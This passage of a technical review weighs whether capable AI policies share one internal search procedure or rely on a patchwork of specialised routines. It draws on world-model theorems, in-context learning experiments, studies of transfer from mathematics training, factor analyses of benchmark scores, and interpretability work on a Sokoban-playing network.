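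Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar case for specialisation. They doubt that one AI that folds both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it developed specialised parts internally. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on protein structures with an architecture and training designed for that task. AlphaFold shows that specialisation can work well, but not how a general system with equal resources would have done. They also deny that specialisation conflicts with the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. A system may need less and less hand-coded knowledge of proteins and still benefit from training only on proteins.

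Practice since 2019 has only partly fitted the services picture. That picture might suggest a separate narrow model for each job, but developers now commonly adapt one large pre-trained model to many jobs. This is evidence that training on many tasks together is economical, but it doesn't show whether the model handles them all with one procedure, because a single network can hold many separate routines as easily as a collection of networks can.

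### New tasks

Ruthenis argues that agents in the real world keep meeting situations they have never faced, which would be a problem for any fixed stock of routines. Part of the answer is that a routine covers more than the cases that shaped it. For example, the fielder's rule works for balls nobody has thrown before. Drexler adds that when no service fits a task exactly, a near match may be a good starting point for further training.

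For tasks that no existing service covers, he proposes a second layer of services that build new ones. The first attempt at such a task is slow because building the new service takes data and computation for training, but after that the task is covered. He adds a third layer, broader and even more resource-intensive, of systems that do AI research and can search through architectures and training methods.

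This reply still requires some general search, but assigns it to the base optimizer, which searches among possible routines when the system builds a service. The routine that eventually acts need not search at all. Where there is time to collect data and train, that may be all the generality anyone needs. It doesn't help a policy that has to get an unfamiliar task right at the first attempt. For example, someone lost in a strange forest can't wait for the system to build a forest-navigation service. The patchwork is enough only if such cases are rare or existing routines handle them tolerably well.

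### Combined tasks

The number of patches can grow quickly when tasks have several independent features. Suppose an office assistant writes on ten subjects, in ten formats, for ten kinds of reader. A separate 300-bit routine for each of the 1,000 combinations would take 300,000 bits. A sensible patchwork would instead have one routine per subject, one per format and one per kind of reader. Those 30 routines would take 9,000 bits, plus a rule for combining them. Drexler expects services to work similarly, with high-level ones delegating parts of a job to narrower ones and coordinating the results.

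The difficulty then shifts to coordinating the routines. If a job takes five steps and any of the 30 routines could perform each step, there are 30<sup>5</sup>, or about 24 million, possible sequences. A coordinator that compares some of these and picks the best is searching internally, and if it does so for every kind of job, it is performing the general search the patchwork was supposed to make unnecessary.

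A patchwork can avoid planning ahead when the right next step is obvious from the current state. After writing a letter, for example, an assistant checks the spelling, whatever the letter is about. Frequent sequences can also become routines themselves. Neither method works well when an early choice limits later ones in ways that vary from job to job. If a trip has a fixed budget, a routine that picks the best flight without considering the hotel may leave too little money for any hotel near the conference, so planning ahead is worthwhile. This is the hardest objection to the patchwork view, and its strength depends on how strongly the parts of real tasks interact, which is an empirical question.

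### The cost of searching at run time

Speed is the patchwork's clearest advantage, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves explain why. They regard mesa-optimization as a way for the base optimizer to delegate work to the policy. They expected a penalty on the policy's running time to disfavour mesa-optimizers, because it gives the base optimizer a reason to do the work in advance and store the results as heuristics.

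They also note that limited computation caps *x*, the amount of optimization a policy can do at run time. In the model with *k* kinds of task, this cap affects the general searcher most. If the searcher tries candidates blindly, *x* bits of optimization require about 2<sup>*x*</sup> trials, so the 50 bits in the table's first row would take about 10<sup>15</sup> per decision. If the policy has time for only about 1,000 trials, or 10 bits, the gain from search with one kind of task drops from 25 bits to 9. With ten kinds, the best *x* was only 5, so the gain stays at 2.5. A search that uses the structure of its problem can get more out of each trial, but to do so across many kinds of task it needs the right structure for each.

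However, the time available to policies is not fixed. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to become more likely in systems that can store intermediate results and return to them, because such systems have longer to finish a computation. Language models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer can do this, and their developers deliberately let them. A fixed number of layers might rule out long searches, but these models can run longer when better answers justify the extra time.

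How much a policy should search also depends on how often each task comes up. A stored routine takes up space even when unused, while a search takes time only when it runs, so routines are better suited to frequent tasks than to rare ones. Suppose a routine takes one step, a search takes 1,000, and 90 per cent of the tasks a policy meets are familiar. A policy that always searches averages 1,000 steps per task. One that uses routines for familiar tasks and searches only for the rest averages about 101, or about 11 if 99 per cent are familiar. The routines and the searcher both add to this mixed policy's description length, so a limit on size might still exclude it. Without such a limit, it is hard to see why training would produce a policy that searches for everything.

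## What competence at many goals proves about a policy

Suitable invented figures can make either kind of policy shorter, so a proof would be more useful than further examples. The world-model theorems mentioned earlier assume only competence. The best known is the main theorem of *General agents contain world models*, and the details of its proof are important here.

### One environment, many goals

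The theorem concerns a single environment with finitely many states. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The policy always receives the current state as input, and every state can be reached from every other through some sequence of actions.

Only the goals vary. A basic goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of basic goals that the policy must complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. One example in the paper is a maintenance robot that can either make a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

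A failure rate of *δ* means that on every goal of depth up to *n*, the policy's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible policy would succeed on a goal 80 per cent of the time, a policy with a failure rate of 0.25 would succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

### Recovering a probability from either-or goals

A robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes and always swings shut again. An observer who doesn't know this figure can work it out by giving the robot goals that can each be met in two ways. The robot meets each goal if it turns left and the door then opens at most *k* times in ten pushes, or if it turns right and the door then opens more than *k* times. The turn doesn't affect the door, but it commits the robot to one way of meeting the goal.

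| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal policy switches from right to left at *k* = 3, the median number of openings, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. A policy with a failure rate of 0.5 only has to pick an option at least half as likely as the other. It might switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

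The observer can do this for every action in every state and so recover the whole transition function. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Each push adds two to the depth and the first turn adds one, so 50 pushes need a depth of 101. With *P* = 0.5, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0, the error is at most about 0.07. Even at a failure rate of 0.9, it is at most about 0.22, and deeper goals reduce it. A policy that usually fails can therefore reveal an accurate model if it sometimes succeeds at very long goals. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045, so the policy could treat the transition as impossible.

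The paper also tests a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for policies trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. All the policies failed completely at some goals, so the method can work even when the theorem's assumption is false. Because these policies were built to plan with a learned model, the experiment shows that the method can recover a model, but not that one forms in policies built without one.

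### Immediate goals are not enough

The bound is useless at a depth of one, and a second theorem in the paper shows that no proof could give a useful bound for goals the policy must achieve at the next step. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to light whichever of two buttons the robot presses. Either choice is then optimal, whether the lamp lights 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. If one button is more likely to light the lamp, an optimal policy's choice shows which, but the observer still can't put any limit on either button's probability of lighting it.

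An environment with 20 states has about a million sets of states, and reaching each set at the next step is a different goal. A policy can be optimal for all million goals without determining a single transition probability. The first theorem depends on the length of the goals, and breadth across many short goals can't replace that length.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes's version of the theorem for policies that choose at random requires a failure rate below one half. This limit excludes a policy that tosses a coin between the two alternatives, which would have at least half the best chance of success on every such goal even though its choices carry no information about the door. Below the limit, the observer can still recover the probabilities, though less accurately. For an optimal policy and 50 pushes of a door that opens half the time, the guaranteed error rises from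 0.07 to about 0.11.

The extension to partially observed environments surprisingly holds even if every state looks the same to the policy, because the goals still refer to the true states. A policy can achieve such a goal even if it cannot detect that it has done so. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal policy in a world where every state looks the same would not need to know the transition probabilities.

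In the proof of this extension, the policy can move completely at random after its first action and still have the best possible chance of success. The goals have no deadline, so random wandering eventually brings the robot back to the door as often as necessary. Only the first choice requires competence, because it depends on which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

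Another of Cifuentes's theorems needs much simpler goals. The original either-or goals list every order in which the successes could occur, and 25 openings in 50 pushes have about 10<sup>14</sup> possible orders. Each simpler goal offers only two sequences, such as one opening or several failures in a row. For the door that opens 30 per cent of the time, an optimal policy chooses three failures (a chance of 0.34) over one opening, but one opening over four failures (0.24). These two choices show that the probability is between 0.276 and 0.318. The guaranteed error also shrinks faster with depth, roughly as (log *n*)/*n* instead of 1/√*n*.

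### Competence in pieces

The original theorem assumes a minimum level of success on every goal up to a given depth. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that this is unrealistic and prove that some policies can't maintain any such minimum at all depths. They take a goal on which the policy falls short of the best possible and require the policy to achieve it repeatedly, returning to the starting state each time. If the policy has 95 per cent of the best achievable chance of succeeding once, it has less than half the best achievable chance of succeeding 14 times in a row.

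This result covers only deterministic, non-optimal policies that act on the current state and the goal, with no memory of what they have already done. The last restriction is severe. Given the goal "turn left at this junction, then come back later and turn right", such a policy always fails because it makes the same turn every time. The proof also assumes that the policy handles each repetition of a goal exactly as it handles that goal on its own, but a policy given the longer goal could act differently.

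Lu and colleagues compare their result to Wolpert and Macready's, which averages over problems. Theirs shows instead that, within one environment, every imperfect policy does badly on some goal. One policy can still be far better than another on average, and the result does not apply to a policy that is optimal for every goal. It also does not rule out a good success rate on all goals up to a fixed depth, which is all that the original theorem assumes.

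Their positive result concerns one transition at a time. If a policy has a failure rate *δ* below one half on a family of goals that test only that transition, the error in its estimated probability is at most

1/(2(*m* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)) + *δP*(1 − *P*)/(1 − 2*δ*),

where *m* is the number of attempts the goals require. The table compares this with the original bound for *P* = 0.5.

| Failure rate | Original bound, 50 attempts | Lu and colleagues, 50 attempts | Original bound, 500 attempts | Lu and colleagues, 500 attempts |
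|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.085 |

The new bound is much tighter for nearly optimal policies. For other policies, its second term stays the same size as the goals require more attempts, so the original bound eventually becomes tighter. Certifying a transition also requires its true probability or a good estimate of it, so the method is suited to auditing a policy in a known environment.

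In one test, policies planned routes through a maze of 625 cells, using models learned from random walks. Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions their method had certified, and the policies reliably fetched the key and opened the door. The policies often got stuck in loops when the researchers placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification.

These policies had accurate models of some parts of the maze and poor models of others, yet each used one route planner throughout. Uneven performance across tasks is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses a patchwork of separate methods rather than a shared search, since gaps in its knowledge could also cause the unevenness.

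### Competence on average

Other theorems assume success on average instead of success on every goal, so their conclusions depend explicitly on the task distribution. Nayebi treats prediction as a series of bets between two outcomes. A policy with low average regret can't often take the wrong side when one side is clearly better. Its memory must then separate any histories that call for different bets, provided that such bets make up enough of the distribution.

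In an invented example, a door opens 90 per cent of the time after one history and 10 per cent after another, equally common history. A policy that can't distinguish the histories wins half its bets on the door, while one that distinguishes them wins 90 per cent. If these bets make up a tenth of all tasks, the lack of memory lowers the average success rate by 4 percentage points. A policy required to come within 3 points of the best possible rate must therefore remember which history occurred. If the bets make up only a hundredth of the tasks, the loss is 0.4 points and the policy can meet the requirement without memory.

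### When the environment changes

All of these theorems keep the environment fixed. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved an earlier, related result in which the environment changes and the objective stays the same.

Someone who checks a barometer to decide whether to take an umbrella relies on a correlation between its readings and rain, which alone doesn't show which influences the other. The readings stop predicting rain if someone sets the barometer by hand, but they still predict it if the climate becomes wetter. To respond well to both changes, the decision rule has to reflect that the weather moves the barometer, not the reverse.

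Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all problems of this type, the optimal policies for a large set of changes determine a causal model. The model includes every variable that affects the objective, along with the direction and probabilities of each influence. Nearly optimal policies determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies for such changes.

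Coping with changes to an environment's variables demands more of a policy than the theorem about goals does. *General agents contain world models* gives the example of two variables that change at the same moment, one of which influences the other. A policy can be optimal for every goal in that environment without any information about the direction of the influence, but it needs that information to cope with changes to the variables themselves.

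But the theorem covers only changes to one underlying process, not a collection of unrelated environments. The prankster alters the barometer but not the weather, so most of what held before still holds. The theorem also requires that the decision not change anything in the environment that the objective depends on. Taking an umbrella meets this condition because it doesn't change the weather. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot in a maze, because the robot's steps change its position.

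The theorem starts from a collection of policies, one for each change, and its proof does not require them to share any internal structure. A patchwork system that recognised each change and switched to a separately tuned policy would satisfy the theorem.

### From information to machinery

The theorems about goals assume that all the goals share one environment, which provides the common structure that the no-free-lunch objection requires. The sticky door opens 30 per cent of the time whatever the robot is trying to achieve, so one fact is useful for every goal that involves the door. If each goal came with a new door and the doors had nothing in common, a policy could succeed only by storing or learning a separate fact for each. Competence at many goals in one environment therefore does require a policy to carry information about that environment, but the theorems don't show that competence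 across unrelated environments requires anything to be shared.

They also use "contain" in a weak sense, since the model only has to be recoverable from the policy's choices, however the policy is built. A table of the robot's first turn for each value of *k* would list "right" for the first three values and "left" for the rest. The point where the entries change gives the probability of 0.3, so the table contains a model of the door as much as any planner does. *General agents contain world models* states that its theorem doesn't establish whether a policy uses the model, for example to plan.

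None of these theorems limits the size of the policy, so none excludes a lookup table. A size limit would matter, because even two states and two actions give 48 basic goals, 2,304 sequences of two basic goals, and about 10<sup>693</sup> ways to combine those sequences into alternatives. Many of these combinations express the same goal, but a table with an entry for each distinct goal would still be far too large to store. A short policy would have to work from the parts of the goal, and a single planner with a stored model is an obvious way to do this. The compression argument is most convincing here, because the goals all come from a few simple rules of combination and the environment never changes.

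That support for a shared planner comes from the size limit and the regularity of the goals, and the recovery theorems add little to it. A policy can meet the goals used in their proofs without planning, by storing one number for each transition, comparing two probabilities and then wandering at random. Defenders of patchworks can therefore accept every theorem here and still deny that competent policies share a search procedure. Answering them would require a theorem that limits the policy's size or running time, uses goals on which random wandering does badly, and lets the environments differ as much as real tasks do.

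## How much structure natural and training tasks share

How much real tasks differ is an empirical question. The compression argument holds only if they are similar enough for one procedure to handle them all. This is a stronger condition than following the same regularities or being learnable by the same training method.

### Common causes in the natural world

A greyscale picture with a million pixels and 256 shades can take 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> forms. A table giving the probability that each one shows a cat would need far more entries than there are atoms in the universe, yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters can classify such pictures well. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) explain this by physics, in that the data people care about mostly come from processes with short descriptions, which neural networks happen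 to represent well.

One of their examples is a microphone that measures air pressure at *n* moments. A model can express the negative logarithm of a recording's probability as a sum of terms. If no term multiplies more than two pressures together, the model has (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 parameters, or 501,501 for 1,000 moments. If each pressure also interacts directly only with its neighbours, about 2,000 parameters remain. If the same rule also holds at every moment, three are enough. Physical laws often have all three properties: few variables multiplied together, local interactions, and rules that stay the same from place to place.

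Lin and colleagues add that complex things usually form in a sequence of simpler steps. The process that turns primordial hydrogen into a galaxy follows from the standard model of particle physics, which has 32 parameters. They prove that an ideal observer can work backwards from the data to the original cause one step at a time, losing only the information that the process itself destroyed. A deep network could do something similar layer by layer.

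This is a good argument that natural tasks share regularities, and it helps explain why one type of network suits many kinds of data. It doesn't imply that networks trained on those tasks share a procedure. For example, a speech recogniser and a galaxy classifier can both exploit local interactions without sharing any weights.

The argument also has limits as an account of the data. Lin and colleagues ask whether a small network could represent a function, not whether training would find it. They note that a simple system usually looks complicated to someone who can't observe some of its variables. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that simple functions in physics don't explain success at recognising images. A network has to get from pixels to objects the size of dogs, and it isn't clear that the functions it uses to do so are simple or familiar.

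A planner could more directly use the similarity between situations that Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues describe in *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021). They treat the world as a collection of causal mechanisms that operate independently, and suggest that a change of circumstances usually alters only a few of them. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen has to find the pans, but water boils and knives cut as before.

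Suppose there are 50 mechanisms, each of which takes 100 bits to describe, and each of 1,000 tasks involves five of them. Describing every task separately takes 500,000 bits. Describing each mechanism once takes 5,000 bits, and specifying which five a task involves takes about 21 bits per task, so the total falls to about 26,000. In the earlier comparison, shared machinery was shorter than a patchwork only if each task needed few bits of settings. A world of reusable mechanisms would help to meet that condition.

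A patchwork of separate routines can also reuse mechanisms. For example, a routine for boiling water is useful in hundreds of recipes, though it doesn't compare plans. A library of shared mechanisms favours a general planner only if the mechanisms combine in too many ways for stored routines to cover, and if one method of planning works with all of the mechanisms.

Wentworth's point about constraints faces a similar difficulty. Limited time and money constrain nearly every human goal, but they are too general to determine which flight to book or which wall to build first. More specific constraints, such as the opening hours of the shops in one town, guide a search much better, but they apply to many goals in that town and few elsewhere.

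### A world much larger than the agent

In *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent can't perceive the world's full state or store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations. Javed and Sutton see this as a reason to build agents that keep learning while they act.

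Lu and colleagues start from this hypothesis. An agent can explore only a tiny part of the space of long-term goals, so they expect its competence to be uneven. They also observe that success often depends on a few critical steps. An online shopping agent may fail because it can't log in or picks the wrong version of an item, while much larger errors about the rest of the site do no harm.

The big world hypothesis rules out a policy that knows everything, but a world can be large without being varied. In a city of a million buildings, each with a 5,000-bit floor plan, an agent with a billion bits of memory could store a fifth of the plans. If every building displays its plan at the entrance, a 4,000-bit path-finding procedure works in all of them and becomes more useful as the city grows. If the buildings display no plans and each has its own rules about doors and lifts, the agent has to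 specialise in one part of the city. A big world therefore favours general procedures when the agent can pick up the missing details as it goes, and local knowledge when it can't.

Nobody has measured which of these cases is more common in the natural world. In training, researchers can choose how many tasks to use and how similar to make them.

### When networks stop memorising tasks

Transformers can often learn a task from examples in their input without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested how many training tasks a network must see before it can do this with new ones. Each task was a list of eight hidden coefficients. Each example contained eight input numbers and their sum, weighted by these coefficients, plus some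 noise. The network saw up to 16 examples and predicted each sum from the examples before it.

A network can estimate a task's coefficients from examples in two good ways. It can memorise the coefficients of all the training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. This gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the coefficients from the examples alone and favours small values. Ridge regression does slightly worse on the training tasks but works on new ones.

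With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising method and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more examples of each task made the networks memorise more, while above it, more examples brought them closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have reduced their training error.

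Storing a list of tasks or learning a formula resembles the choice between a table of turns and a path-finder. A list of 32,768 tasks contains 262,144 coefficients, while the formula stays the same length however many tasks there are. A smaller network switched from the list to the formula earlier, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and stronger weight decay also made the switch happen with fewer tasks. Lack of space may not fully explain the switch, because the larger network had roughly 1.6 million weights, several times the number of coefficients it would have had to store.

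Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They trained transformers separately on regression, a classification task, and a task of guessing the contents of an urn from a series of draws. In each setting, they modelled the log-odds of memorising over the general method as

*γN*<sup>1−*α*</sup> Δ*L* − (*K*<sub>M</sub><sup>*β*</sup> − *K*<sub>G</sub><sup>*β*</sup>) ln 2.

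Here *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is the advantage of memorising in training loss, and *K*<sub>M</sub> and *K*<sub>G</sub> are the compressed sizes of the memorising and general methods. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the data. Early in training the complexity term is larger, which favours the general method. The accuracy term grows with training and may overtake it. With *α* = 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed before memorising replaced the general method.

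The model predicted the networks' behaviour very accurately, even in runs it hadn't been fitted to, and it did worse without the preference for simplicity. That is good evidence for the compression argument's premise that training favours short policies. But given enough training, a small advantage in accuracy can overcome this preference, which was also weaker in wider networks. Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that training above the threshold only brings networks closer to the general method. In their urn experiments, even networks with many training tasks drifted slowly towards memorising.

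Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found with another kind of task, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, that the length of a policy doesn't fully determine which policy training finds. Their sequences moved among ten states, and the probability of each next state depended only on the current one. A table of these probabilities defines a task. A network can identify which table produced a sequence and recall that table, or it can count how often each state has followed the current one so far, which works for any table.

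With fewer than about 94 tables, the networks memorised the tables and never learned to count transitions. With between about 94 and an estimated 7,000, they learned to count but eventually switched to memorising. With more, they seem to lack the capacity to store the tables, so the general method of counting should last however long training continues.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to how quickly training finds each method. Near 94 tables, some networks learned the general method and others memorised, though they differed only in their random starting weights. When the researchers slowed the learning of the general method, the threshold roughly doubled, although neither method had changed in length. Telling the network which table was in use made memorising faster and raised the threshold about tenfold. So even when a short general policy exists, training can settle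 on a memorised one that it finds sooner.

### Similar, dissimilar and unrelated tasks

In these experiments, one formula solves every task a network is given. Two regression tasks may have unrelated coefficients, but the same method recovers both sets. The results therefore show that training can find a shared procedure, which is more than a shared learning method, when a short one exists. They don't show whether most real tasks have such a procedure.

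Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, came closer to addressing this question by varying how similar the training tasks were. Each task was again a list of coefficients, this time ten, which can be pictured as an arrow pointing in some direction. The training tasks included every direction within a certain angle of a central one, and the test tasks covered all directions.

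When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks learned a specialised method that worked well only near the training directions. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well in every direction, including the one opposite the centre. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135 degrees.

In ten dimensions, the directions within 120 degrees of the centre make up about 94 per cent of the total, and those within 135 degrees about 99 per cent. The networks therefore learned the fully general method only after training on tasks from most of the space. They did extrapolate, because the direction opposite the centre was still 60 degrees from the nearest training task.

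Specialisation also helped when networks had only a few examples. Those trained on a narrow range of directions did better within that range than ordinary least squares, the standard general method, because their training had already narrowed down roughly where the answer would be. Training that rewards quick success on familiar tasks may therefore favour the specialised method.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the switch from memorising to generalising persists when the training tasks favour some directions over others, which is surely more realistic than an even distribution. The point at which the switch occurs doesn't depend on the choice of test tasks.

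None of these experiments mixes tasks that need different methods, so they don't show what happens when tasks are unrelated. Networks can have trouble even with closely related tasks if the shared method takes too much computation. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) tested transformers on parity tasks, in which the answer depends on whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd. With two hidden positions out of ten, there are only 45 pairs to check against the examples, so a short search would solve every task. Yet transformers that had to answer without writing intermediate steps did worse as the number of tasks grew, even on new inputs for tasks they had trained on. This fits Vendrov's argument that a short search procedure is of little use to a network without enough steps to run it.

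These thresholds are also hard to apply to language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, or how to measure the diversity of those tasks. Counting documents would not be enough, because in their experiments, when task diversity was below the threshold, adding data without making the tasks more diverse worsened performance on new tasks.

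### What practice at mathematics does for other skills

Transfer studies train a model on one subject and test it on others, which avoids the need to count tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the language model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and others to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. The table gives percentage scores for the original model, the reinforcement-learning copy and the copy that imitated the longer solutions.

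| Test | Original | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both copies of the model improved greatly at mathematics, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning improved at every other skill in the table. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast among more than 20 existing models. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's outputs and internal representations less, so part of its advantage may be that it preserves more of what the model already knows.

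The average exaggerates how much transferred. Huan and colleagues compare relative gains, which on the four non-mathematical reasoning tests averaged about 80 per cent of the gain in mathematics. Most of this comes from the planning test, where both copies rose from about 11 per cent to well over 60. Without that test, the figure would be about 15 per cent. The original model may have failed the planning test for some simple reason, such as not giving answers in the required form.

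Later results on transfer are mixed. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that small Qwen models trained on mathematics kept or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and programming. It concludes that reasoning patterns transfer, but unchanged scores are weak evidence of transfer. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found gains on other mathematics tests but little transfer to programming, science or logic. Its largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at one kind of logic puzzle as training continued.

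In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming without improving everything else. So the same two subjects can appear to share a lot of structure or very little, depending on what the model could already do.

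Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions before and after mathematics training on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's attempts at that question. The original model may already have been able to use these strategies, because 16 attempts will usually miss a strategy that a model uses only 2 per cent of the time.

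In one model of transfer, a policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that work on the training problems, and this preference spreads to other problems the network treats as similar. In a simplified limit of the model, the policy keeps only the most favoured strategies, in the same proportions to one another as before. Suppose that before training the policy tries algebra on half of its attempts at a new problem, exhaustive search on 30 per cent and a diagram on 20 per cent, and that training favours algebra and search equally. Search then rises to 37.5 per cent and the diagram disappears. The policy therefore improves if only search works on the new problem, but it can no longer solve the problem if only the diagram works.

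In this account, a selector chooses among a library of strategies. This is very close to a patchwork policy, and it predicts both useful transfer and forgetting. When training on mathematics improves programming, we can infer that the two share something the model can use, but transfer alone doesn't show whether that is a strategy, a habit of checking answers or a general search.

### Correlated scores without a general ability

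Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which might suggest that they have a single general ability. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed leaderboard scores for more than 1,200 models and found that one factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Both studies used models that are now old.

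Charles Spearman argued in 1904 that correlations among people's test scores reveal a general intelligence. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised the main objection to this kind of inference in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), where he argued that overlapping sets of independent abilities would produce the same pattern.

Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities, all equally variable, and each test score is the sum of 50 of them chosen at random. Two tests will share 25 abilities on average. Their correlation is the number of shared abilities divided by the number in each test, so it will be about 0.5. The overlap varies little by chance, with about two-thirds of all pairs of tests sharing between 23 and 27 abilities. The table shows the results for ten tests when each draws on fewer or more abilities. Its last column gives the approximate share of the variation that a single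 factor would appear to explain, measured by the first principal component.

| Abilities per test | Average number shared | Typical correlation | Share for one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 19% |
| 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 80 | 64 | 0.8 | 82% |

A single factor can therefore explain more than 80 per cent of the variation even when there are 100 independent abilities. Thomson's model does reuse abilities, since each one contributes to many tests. But when each test draws on 50 of the 100 abilities, any given ability has only about a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to all ten tests, so this reuse doesn't require a central procedure.

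Language models also score consistently across tests because some have had far more training than others. Suppose a third of the models have learned 20 per cent of a large set of unrelated routines, a third have learned 50 per cent, and a third 80 per cent. If each model learned its routines at random, the models' scores on two tests of 50 routines each, with no routine in common, will have a correlation of about 0.94, even though each model is only a collection of unrelated routines.

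Ilić found a correlation of only 0.49 between a model's size and its score on the general factor, so size accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that score. Training data and methods may account for much of the rest, since a developer who improves them tends to improve many skills at once. The general factor may therefore reflect how well developers train their models, and it doesn't show that any one model uses the same procedure on two different tests.

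## What trained networks contain

Networks with similar scores can work very differently inside, so the most direct way to find out whether a network reuses one search is to examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact, such as a future move, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes to match.

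### A search procedure in a box-pushing game

The clearest example of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of its rules. The network runs through its layers three times before each move.

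The researchers' probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, its plans improved.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They changed the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. When they did this in the final layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random changes of a similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

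*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network of the same design builds its routes. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 channels, the numbers represent the directions in which the agent or a box will move from each square. Learned weights extend a route by passing activation from one square to the next. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

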